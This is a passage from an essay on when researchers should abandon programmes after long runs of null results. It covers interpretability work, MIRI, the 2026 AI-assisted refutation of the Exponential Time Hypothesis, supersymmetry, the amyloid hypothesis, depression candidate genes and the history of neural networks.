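| 2025 | Ordinary models have tangled circuits, so OpenAI trained simpler ones | Circuits will be much smaller and pass a stricter test | True, for small models |
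| 2026 | The evidence for superposition looked weak, so Goodfire returned to neurons | Short descriptions will predict when neurons activate | True, for one model |

From the middle of 2024 the work on autoencoders was degenerating by Lakatos's standard. It produced repairs, better scores and one important prediction that failed. The wider programme was not degenerating, because two later changes led to predictions that came true, though the evidence for this is limited. DeepMind's first decision, to do less work on autoencoders, follows from this record. Its second, to move away from ambitious work and urge more researchers to do the same, depends instead on DeepMind's view of how much time is left.

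The belief threshold explains the second decision better, because it rises when a team's other work becomes more valuable. By late 2025, null results had lowered the team's estimate of its chances of success, and more interesting models had made its other work more valuable. Either change could have been enough to prompt the decision.

The team could probably have decided a year earlier. At the end of 2023 it could have written down a requirement that autoencoders match a well-tuned linear probe on one useful task within twelve months. The team admitted that it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured itself on such tasks, and the test it eventually ran used mostly public datasets.

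### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety non-profit in Berkeley, California, made a more drastic stop with much less public evidence. In 2017 it began a new research push to find ways to build AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to training neural networks and then trying to interpret them. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default, partly because it feared they might speed up dangerous AI.

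In December 2020 MIRI said that this push had "largely failed". Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some separate theoretical work continued, but MIRI said it was still looking for a replacement. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to make advanced AI safe in time, and it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

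MIRI deserves credit for saying plainly that its main project had failed, which is unusual. But because it had published so little, other researchers could not tell whether the hard core was wrong, the methods were poor or the team was too small, nor could they avoid repeating its failures. By contrast, someone who doubts DeepMind's verdict on autoencoders can rerun a similar comparison with a better design, as several groups have since done in effect.

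DeepMind's researchers could also apply their skill with model internals to the next problem within weeks, while MIRI took about three years to settle on a new strategy, which needed different people.

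## Long runs of null results in computing theory, physics, medicine and genetics

DeepMind changed its plans for sparse autoencoders after null results that came within about a year. Researchers in other sciences have had null results for decades. Computer scientists looked for a fast way to solve a logic problem, physicists for supersymmetric particles, drug companies for an Alzheimer's treatment that works by removing the protein amyloid, and psychiatrists for the particular genes behind depression.

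### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three of the switches and holds if at least one of them is in its given position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, notes that engineers can put many problems in chip design and scheduling into this form. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number, so trying every setting of n switches takes about 2ⁿ steps.

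Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, described the simplest improvement in an interview with The Peterman Post. The three switches in any rule have eight joint settings, and exactly one of them breaks the rule. A program can therefore try only the other seven and repeat the process on the remaining switches, which takes about 1.91ⁿ steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a catalogue entry from August 2026, gives the record as about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is roughly 400 billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination, but adding ten more switches still multiplies the work by about 15.

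In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Only an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than n would contradict the hypothesis, so a better record such as 1.2ⁿ would not.

Researchers kept working on 3-SAT, but many also began to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in other work. Lance Fortnow gives examples in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If ETH is true, for instance, nobody can do much better than brute force at finding a group of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. The hypothesis gave people a reason to stop looking for faster algorithms for many other problems.

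The main support for ETH was the long failure to find a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Beame argues in the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) that fifty years of effort had barely improved on brute force, and that ETH is reasonable if the resulting algorithms show the problem's true difficulty. Gasarch wrote down his own reasons around the same time and published them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He called the many failed attempts "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem with easily checked solutions, which seems too much to hope for. He knew of no comparable theorem supporting ETH.

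Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the strong form of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), he criticised people who doubted P ≠ NP because earlier results had been surprising. He thought they were picking out a few surprises, like someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have. There had been no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. Williams, who gave P = NP a 20% chance, read the record differently. He told the interviewer that proofs that a problem is hard rarely surprise anyone, but people keep finding algorithms that are faster than seemed possible.

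### What the failures had been evidence of

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write). Both companies checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

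OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power of n × log log n ÷ √(log n) steps, with some constant multiplying the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 0.75n when n is 2⁶⁴, and 0.5n when n is 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits. The exponent eventually falls below every fixed multiple of n, which is all that a refutation requires. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

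The decades of failure were good evidence that no practical fast algorithm was within reach, and the refutation has not changed that. The failures were much weaker evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is a claim about all possible algorithms on inputs of every size. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that all three known approaches run into the same limit as the rules get longer, and that researchers had proposed a further hardness hypothesis for this reason. An obstacle shared by the three approaches would have produced the same pattern, and in that case further failures of the same kind added very little evidence.

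The missing idea was not especially long or advanced. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which needs no outside results, a month after the announcements. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. A short proof is much easier to find when you know that one exists. Still, few people look for a proof when their field regards the question as practically closed, which is probably part of the reason finding one took 27 years.

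In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers had confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but he is more persuaded by a simple model of the primes that predicts almost exactly how many ways each even number can be split into two primes. A precise prediction can fail in many ways, so its success is stronger evidence. Fifty years without a faster algorithm for 3-SAT is more like the computer checks, because it shows only that a pattern has not broken yet.

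According to 许, Impagliazzo and Paturi joined Williams, without pay, to check and explain the refutation of their own hypothesis, although Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent them completely unreadable.

Despite the refutation, the problems that seemed hard because of ETH may still be hard, and Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Gasarch's favourite assumptions about two other problems were refuted in the same month, though by tiny margins. One of these problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and its best known running time dropped from n² to n^1.9992. Gasarch suggests assuming instead that nobody will get below n^1.5, at least until an AI does. His replacement for ETH is also weaker than the original. Both new assumptions rest on the same failed attempts to find faster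 algorithms that supported the old ones, so they deserve less confidence than people gave the old ones.

### Supersymmetry

Nobody knows what fraction of the possible 3-SAT algorithms researchers have tried. Particle physicists can track their progress more easily, because each failed search rules out a known range of masses.

Supersymmetry, which dates from the early 1970s, proposes that every known type of particle has a partner that experiments have not yet seen. The Large Hadron Collider has searched for these partners since 2010, mostly by looking for collisions in which energy seems to vanish because the lightest partner has escaped the detector. By 2024 its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, had excluded gluinos, the partners of the particles that hold quarks together, up to about 2.3 TeV, and top squarks, the partners of the top quark, up to about 1.3 TeV. (One TeV is roughly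 the mass of a thousand protons.) These limits assume that the lightest partner is much lighter than the gluino or top squark. If the masses are close together, the collision leaves little for a detector to pick up, and the limits are considerably weaker.

How much these null results should lower belief in supersymmetry depends on the masses the theory led people to expect for the partner particles. Suppose supersymmetry had a 50% chance of being true before the searches. If the top squark's mass was equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 0.1 TeV and 10¹³ TeV, excluding masses up to 1.3 TeV lowers that chance to 48%. If the theory instead implied a 90% chance of a mass below 1.3 TeV, the same searches lower it to 9%.

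### Naturalness as a stopping condition

Physicists expected light partners because of an argument called naturalness. In the accepted theory, quantum effects from heavy particles should push the mass of the Higgs boson far above its measured value of 125 GeV (0.125 TeV), unless large contributions happen to cancel almost exactly. Supersymmetry makes them cancel automatically, but only if the partners are not too heavy. A rough version of the usual estimate for the top squark is:

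Δ = (2 ÷ m_h²) × (3 ÷ 4π²) × m² × L

Here m_h is the mass of the Higgs boson and m is the mass of the top squarks. L is the logarithm of the ratio between the energy at which the partners acquire their masses and m. Δ measures how precise the remaining cancellation has to be, so a Δ of 50 means one part in 50.

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used a tolerance of one part in ten to calculate how heavy the partners could be, which comes close to a stopping condition. With L at 3, a low value, top squarks would have to be lighter than about 0.6 TeV. The collider's first run, which ended in early 2013, had already excluded them up to about 0.7 TeV under favourable assumptions. But a tolerance of one part in a hundred raises the limit to 1.85 TeV, which the searches have not reached. And if L is 30, as it is in models where the masses originate at extremely high energies, one part in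 ten would require top squarks below 0.19 TeV. Physicists never agreed on the tolerance or on L, so no result could meet the condition for all of them.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that naturalness is an unsound standard, because calling a cancellation improbable requires knowing how probable the different values of nature's constants are, and we have only one universe to observe. Defenders can point to 1974, when Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experiments found it. But the same reasoning fails badly for the energy of empty space, which is smaller than the natural estimate by an enormous factor. Given this mixed record, naturalness is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but a poor reason to be certain that something is there.

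Some theorists kept supersymmetry but gave up naturalness, the principle that had led physicists to expect partner particles light enough for colliders to find. In 2004 Nima Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos proposed a version in which most partners are far too heavy for any collider to produce, but the theory can still account for dark matter and for the merging of three of the forces at high energy. At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, physicists had bet on whether a partner would be found. The losers paid in cognac in 2016, but nobody had promised to change their research.

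Continuing the searches is still sensible, because the collider runs for other reasons and another analysis of its data costs relatively little. An upgrade due around 2030 should extend the search for gluinos to masses of about 3 TeV. Building a new collider mainly to find the partners would be much harder to justify, because without the naturalness argument nobody can say what energy would be enough to produce them. Branahl seems right that the excluded versions are degenerating, but that verdict does not apply to the versions nobody can test.

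### The amyloid account of Alzheimer's disease

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and that the other damage follows from it. Genetic evidence supports this hypothesis. People with rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid develop Alzheimer's early, and a mutation found in Iceland that reduces amyloid production protects against the disease.

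Drugs based on this idea then failed for about twenty years. Semagacestat, which blocked an enzyme that makes amyloid, left patients worse off than a placebo did, and Eli Lilly stopped its trials in 2010. Verubecestat cut amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than half without helping them. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab, which were meant to help the body clear amyloid, failed in trials with thousands of patients.

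Each failed trial of an anti-amyloid drug for Alzheimer's disease ruled out one drug, at one dose, at one stage of the disease. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could blame the assumptions behind a trial instead of the hypothesis, and sometimes they were right. In one bapineuzumab trial, more than a third of the patients who had brain scans had no significant amyloid to remove. Supporters also suggested that the doses were too low, that the drugs bound to the wrong form of amyloid, or that treatment came too late. Companies dropped individual drugs but continued the programme. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that researchers with other ideas had struggled for years to get grants and publish papers.

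Aducanumab's trials show how hard it was to interpret even a single result. Biogen stopped two of them in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial showed a benefit and the other did not. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021 against its advisers' view, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

The clearest positive result came from lecanemab, another antibody. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, gave either the drug or a placebo to 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's and confirmed amyloid. Over 18 months, patients worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on the placebo, on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. The difference of 0.45 points means the drug slowed decline by 27%, or about five months at the placebo group's rate. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients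 on lecanemab and 1.7% on the placebo. They showed small bleeds or similar signs in 17.3% and 9.0%. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but some cases were serious. The risk is highest for people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant.

### Vindication or degeneration

Supporters see a successful prediction, which counts as progress by Lakatos's test. They had predicted that an antibody that clears plaques from early-stage patients would slow their decline, and no rival theory predicted this. The trial's designers had planned for a difference of about 0.37 points, and the observed difference was larger. A second antibody, donanemab, then slowed decline by a similar amount in a trial of 1,736 people.

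Critics argue that if amyloid drives the disease, removing it should have helped patients more. Lecanemab reduced amyloid, on average, to below the level at which a scan counts as positive, but patients still had most of the decline expected without the drug. Ebell and colleagues (2024) pooled trials of eight antibodies with about 23,000 participants and found that the benefits, including lecanemab's, were smaller than the change doctors usually regard as noticeable to a patient. Critics also point out that swelling on a scan may have revealed to some patients and doctors who was receiving the drug.

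The two sides are partly judging different hard cores. Lecanemab's result counts against the claim that amyloid keeps the disease going, and in favour of the claim that amyloid starts it and matters less later. The second claim predicts that treatment before symptoms will work better, but the evidence for this is mixed. Solanezumab did not help in a trial of 1,169 symptom-free people with amyloid over four and a half years, but it does not clear plaques. Bateman and colleagues (2025) studied people with mutations that cause early Alzheimer's. Among the 22 who began without symptoms and took a plaque-clearing antibody for longest, the risk of developing symptoms fell by about half, though the group was so small that chance could explain the result. Eisai, which developed lecanemab, reported in 2025 that patients who had taken it for four years had declined about 1.75 points less than similar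 patients in an older observational study. Supporters expect a growing gap, but this comparison was not randomised.

No rival has overtaken the amyloid programme. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide, a diabetes drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain by a different route, had failed to slow Alzheimer's disease in two trials with about 3,800 people. Funders should probably pay for trials in people without symptoms, which test the claim that still has support, and be much more reluctant to fund another antibody for people who already have dementia. Before each trial, supporters should state how small an effect would persuade them that amyloid is only a minor cause.

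### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for a little over a third of the differences in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s reading even a single genetic variant was expensive, so researchers chose genes they already had reason to suspect, especially those connected with serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants affect. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 young New Zealanders, those with the short form of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that controls a serotonin gene, were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of studies of this variant followed.

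Early doubts came from Risch and colleagues (2009), who combined 14 studies totalling 14,250 people and found no effect of the variant, with or without stress. A larger review in 2011, which included more kinds of study, did find an effect. In the same year Duncan and Keller reviewed a decade of research on psychiatric genes and life events, and found that 96% of first reports were statistically significant but only 27% of attempts to repeat them were. One would expect this pattern if researchers published positive results that arose by chance and left the other results unpublished.

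Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, tested the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten studies of depression, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They wrote their analysis plan in advance and tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of hardship, including childhood trauma. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants was linked to depression, alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

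The earlier studies were far too small to show anything. Suppose a variant explains 0.01% of the differences between people, a realistic effect size for depression. A study of 350 people would have a 5.4% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. A study of 443,264 people would almost certainly detect the effect.

Genome-wide studies, which test millions of variants without choosing any in advance, have confirmed that genes affect depression. In 2025, an international group reported 697 associated variants from a study of about five million people. The mistake was to assume that a few genes have large effects and that researchers could guess which ones.

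This research declined slowly and unevenly. In 2012 the journal Behavior Genetics said it would normally publish candidate-gene findings only if they came from large enough studies and had been replicated, and most specialists had moved to genome-wide methods by then. But psychologists and psychiatrists kept publishing small studies of 5-HTTLPR, some after 2019. By that time a laboratory could read one variant cheaply and add it to a study it was already running, so there was little financial pressure to stop.

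### Comparing the four

| Case | Length of the run | What one more failure ruled out | Has one test covered the whole claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 55 years from the first proof of its importance, 27 from ETH | One more algorithm, out of an unknown number | Yes, a proof |
| Supersymmetry | About 50 years, 16 of them at the Large Hadron Collider | A known range of masses | No, the possible masses extend far beyond any collider |
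| Amyloid | About 20 years before lecanemab | One drug, dose and stage of disease | No, though trials before symptoms come closer |
| Candidate genes | About 20 years | Almost nothing, because the studies were too small | Yes, genome-wide data |

ETH and the candidate-gene claims got clear answers because each could be tested as a whole. In both cases the tools came largely from outside the programme. Cheap genotyping and very large medical databases were used for much more than depression research, and the AI systems that refuted ETH were also solving problems across mathematics. Supersymmetry and the amyloid hypothesis have no such test, so their supporters can always move to a part of the claim that nobody has examined.

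A team with a long run of failures should therefore work out what a test of the whole claim would need, and compare that with what another variation on its approach would need. The candidate-gene researchers could have done this. Three hundred studies of 350 people include 105,000 participants, enough to give a single analysis a 90% chance of detecting the genetic variant in the example. Analysed separately, the studies led to two decades of argument. If nobody can run the test, as with supersymmetry, a small group can watch for a better instrument while the others work on something else.

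Researchers do not always stop when a clear answer arrives, however. Most geneticists had left candidate genes years before Border's study, and some psychologists continued after it. Four cases also show very little about science in general. Even if only half of all clear answers came from tests of a whole claim, two clear answers would both come from such tests one time in four. Famous cases are also a biased sample. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems in the collection released three weeks before the ETH result, but these were under 10% of the problems it had been given.

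## Restarting a stopped programme: neural networks

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, yet most researchers gave up on them twice, in the late 1960s and again in the late 1990s. Those who left and the few who stayed had to decide without knowing whether neural networks would succeed. Their decisions show how researchers can stop a programme and still leave a restart possible.

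### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might learn. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the Mark 1, the room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's group built. Fixed, mostly random wires joined its 400 light sensors to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections ran from those to eight output units. Each adjustable connection was an electrical dial turned by a small motor.

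An output unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold:

output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here each v is an input (0 or 1), each w is a weight and θ is the threshold. Nobody programs the weights. The machine sees an example and gives an answer, and the weights change only if the answer is wrong:

new w = old w + step × (correct output − actual output) × v

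The threshold moves by one step in the opposite direction from the weights. Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire when either is on. It starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 0.1. When only the first input is on, the sum is 0.2 and the unit fails to fire, so the first weight rises to 0.3 and the threshold drops to 0.4. The unit now gets every other case right but still fails on this one. A second correction raises the first weight to 0.4 and lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the unit then makes no mistakes.

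Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives all the right answers, his rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, but for many tasks no such weights exist.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, both supporters of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with one layer of adjustable weights. The simplest task a single unit cannot perform is exclusive-or, in which it must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Researchers had been discussing this example in print since at least 1961.

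| Inputs | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The second and third rows together require w₁ + w₂ to be at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. This contradicts the last row, so no weights will work.

Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. If the inputs connect to the output with weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a sum of 1, so the output fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

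Minsky and Papert's main theorems concerned the whole machine, including the association units, and how many sensors a single unit would have to be connected to. To tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, at least one unit must be connected to all of them. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the number of connections needed grows with the size of the grid, and on a grid of 100 by 100 it runs to many hundreds. A perceptron was supposed to work by combining many small, local observations, and it could not do these tasks that way, though a short program on an ordinary computer could do both.

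Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight, but a weak defence of it as a useful machine.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, that Minsky and Papert ignored Rosenblatt's chapters on multilayer machines in the mathematical part of their book. Those chapters included a learning method that passed errors backwards through the network.

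### Whether the book caused the decline

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in neural network research and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field several years before *Perceptrons* appeared, though the book is popularly blamed for ending the research.

Bernard Widrow recalled that his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with two adjustable layers. Around 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where the learning rule he had developed for single-layer networks worked well. At about the same time, Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine, Minos. The group turned to a mobile robot called Shakey and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language LISP.

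Rosenblatt carried on, planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak. But he could not get large grants, and an official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, recalled that this was already true well before the book came out. American science funding had also grown more slowly from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

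The book therefore cannot have driven Widrow and Rosen out, though its arguments may have contributed, since Minsky had been making them for years. Rosenblatt had himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. The book probably did more to discourage people from coming back. Olazaran shows that many people took a proof about single-layer networks as a verdict on the whole approach.

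He goes further and argues that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, and so cannot explain the ending. That is hard to accept here, because Widrow and Rosen had good reason to want multilayer networks to succeed and gave up on them because they could not train them.

In about 1970, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, took Minsky a method for training several layers of a neural network at once. By Werbos's account, Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had thought it impractical, because such methods usually got stuck before reaching a good solution. Werbos's thesis committee did not think the method was enough for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting. It had little influence on neural network research for more than a decade.

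### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

It is easy to see how an output unit should change, because somebody knows the correct answer. A hidden unit has no correct answer of its own. Backpropagation, the method Werbos had found, works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no sign that a small change in a weight was a step in the right direction. The usual choice in the 1980s was:

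output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the weighted sum minus the threshold. If the output unit gives o and the correct answer is t, its error signal is:

δₒ = (t − o) × o × (1 − o)

A hidden unit with output h, joined to it by a weight w, then has the signal:

δₕ = h × (1 − h) × w × δₒ

If the hidden unit feeds several others, the formula uses the sum of w × δ over all of them. The same calculation gives the signals for the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. For example, if o is 0.6 and should be 1, δₒ is 0.096. If h is 0.5 and w is 0.8, δₕ is 0.019. Each weight changes by a small step size times the signal of the unit it leads to times the output of the unit it comes from.

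In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could learn exclusive-or and many other tasks this way. The expert systems business was then close to its peak, but symbolic AI was already struggling with perception and learning. Within a few years, thousands of researchers had taken up neural networks.

Papert was unimpressed by the 1986 networks, pointing out that they were tiny and that researchers could easily have run the same demonstrations on the computers of 1970. He meant this as a criticism, but it also implies that the field went without a workable experiment for about fifteen years because it lacked an idea and people willing to try it.

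### The second decline

Backpropagation had a weakness in networks with many layers. In the example above, the error signal shrank to a fifth of its size as it passed back through one layer. The factor h × (1 − h) is never more than 0.25, so with weights of about 1, ten layers reduce the signal to a millionth or less, and the layers nearest the input learn almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this vanishing gradient problem in 1991.

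Networks with only a few layers did work, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories used them to read handwriting on cheques. But the networks needed a lot of labelled data, which few people had, and took days or weeks to train.

By 1995 neural networks also had a strong rival, the support vector machine, which separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, whereas training a neural network can end in a poor one. In a comparison LeCun's group published that year, a support vector machine misclassified 1.1% of handwritten digits, the same as one of the group's best single networks. Three such networks combined misclassified 0.7%.

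That March two researchers at Bell Laboratories made two bets for dinner. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 theorists would understand why large networks worked as well as they did. Both men lost, but in the meantime opinion moved towards Vapnik's view. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft recalled that the organisers of the conference now called NeurIPS had found in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

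### The groups that continued

A few groups kept working on neural networks, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New Jersey and later New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds collaboration between scientists in different places, began a small programme on neural computation led by Hinton, with LeCun and Bengio as members.

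In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of training a deep network one layer at a time, so that each layer began with sensible weights before backpropagation adjusted them all. Without using any knowledge of how images are laid out, the network misclassified 1.25% of a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for the best support vector machine and 1.5% for ordinary backpropagation.

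The decisive result came in 2012 in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built. Each program could make five guesses per photograph from 1,000 categories, and it was marked wrong if none was right. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

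AlexNet's design was close to that of the networks LeCun had used to read cheques, but it had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as his best-known network of 1998, and it learned from 1.2 million pictures. Its hidden units passed on any positive sum unchanged, so their slope for such sums was 1 instead of at most 0.25, and the error signal faded much less. Krizhevsky trained each network in five or six days on two graphics cards sold for video games.

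### What each rule would have advised

| | Belief threshold | Lakatos's test | Shared-obstacle check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Build no more single-layer machines, but pay a few people to look for a way to train more layers | Degenerating, so most people should move to symbolic AI | Every machine lacked the same thing, a way to train more than one layer |
| 1995 | Use networks where they already pay, and postpone deep ones | Progressive in reading handwriting, but the rival had the better theory | Slow computers and small datasets held back every attempt, so retest as they grow |
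| 2006 | Restart on a small scale | One new prediction came true, narrowly | The obstacle to depth may have gone, so test on something harder |

By 1969, Rosenblatt's boldest claims, such as that his machine was "capable of having original ideas", had not come true. Widrow's rule did succeed on antennas, a use nobody had designed it for, but this helped engineers who wanted a single adaptive unit and did not advance the larger aim.

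The belief threshold would have given different results for theorists and machines. Suppose a researcher in 1962 thought there was a 50% chance that a usable training rule existed, and expected the search to take ten years on average if it did. After seven years of failure, she would put the chance at 33%. Paying one theorist to continue would be worthwhile if success was worth more than about 30 years of the theorist's salary, which it plainly was. If she had started at 5%, success would have had to be worth more than about 390 years of salary, which is much less obvious.

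Hindsight affects the choice between those starting figures. We know that a rule existed and was short, but a sceptic in 1969 could reasonably have chosen 5%. The shared-obstacle check depends less on hindsight, because the researchers had named the obstacle themselves. They could not know, however, that part of the trouble lay in their machines' all-or-nothing units.

In 1995 the obvious obstacles were computing power and data. A laboratory could have forecast computing power, since computers had been getting faster at a steady rate for decades. If speed doubles every two years, it rises tenfold in a little under seven, so the laboratory could have planned to train a deeper network in about 2002 and again in about 2008. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland did something very close to this, using graphics cards to train networks of several layers with ordinary backpropagation.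 They cut the error rate on the handwritten digits to 0.35%.

Nobody in 1995 could say whether deep networks needed ten times as much computing power or a million times as much. A retest in 2002 might well have failed, and each failure would have looked like another reason to give up. In the meantime, support vector machines were a sensible choice for most people.

The evidence in 2006 was weak. The gap between 1.25% and 1.4% is 15 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be luck, and handwritten digits were an old test. This evidence justified a small restart but not a large one. Suppose a prize is worth 1,000 times the yearly cost of a small programme and takes ten years on average to win. The belief threshold is then 1%. For a programme that costs a hundred times as much and is no faster, the threshold is 100%, so nobody should start it. The Canadian institute was therefore right to spend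 a little before there was much evidence, and other funders were right to wait.

Hinton's group was also partly wrong about what had held neural networks back. Training one layer at a time turned out to be unnecessary once researchers had more data, faster chips and better units, and AlexNet did not use it. A restart can succeed even if its founders misjudged what was missing, provided they keep testing against the best alternative.

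### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win over a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Neural networks are her main example. Training one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because they worked through instructions in sequence and had to keep fetching data from memory. Graphics chips, which were developed to draw pictures, could do thousands of the multiplications at once.

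Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software also mattered, because the AI languages LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI but were awkward for neural networks.

Her argument explains the second decline better than the first. Papert's point about the 1986 demonstrations shows that the computers of 1970 did not prevent anyone from inventing or testing backpropagation. But an earlier start would probably not have led to an earlier AlexNet. A commenter in the forum discussion *the perceptron controversy* argues that special circuits for neural networks would have used too much silicon at a time when designers saved it by reusing the same small circuit for everything.

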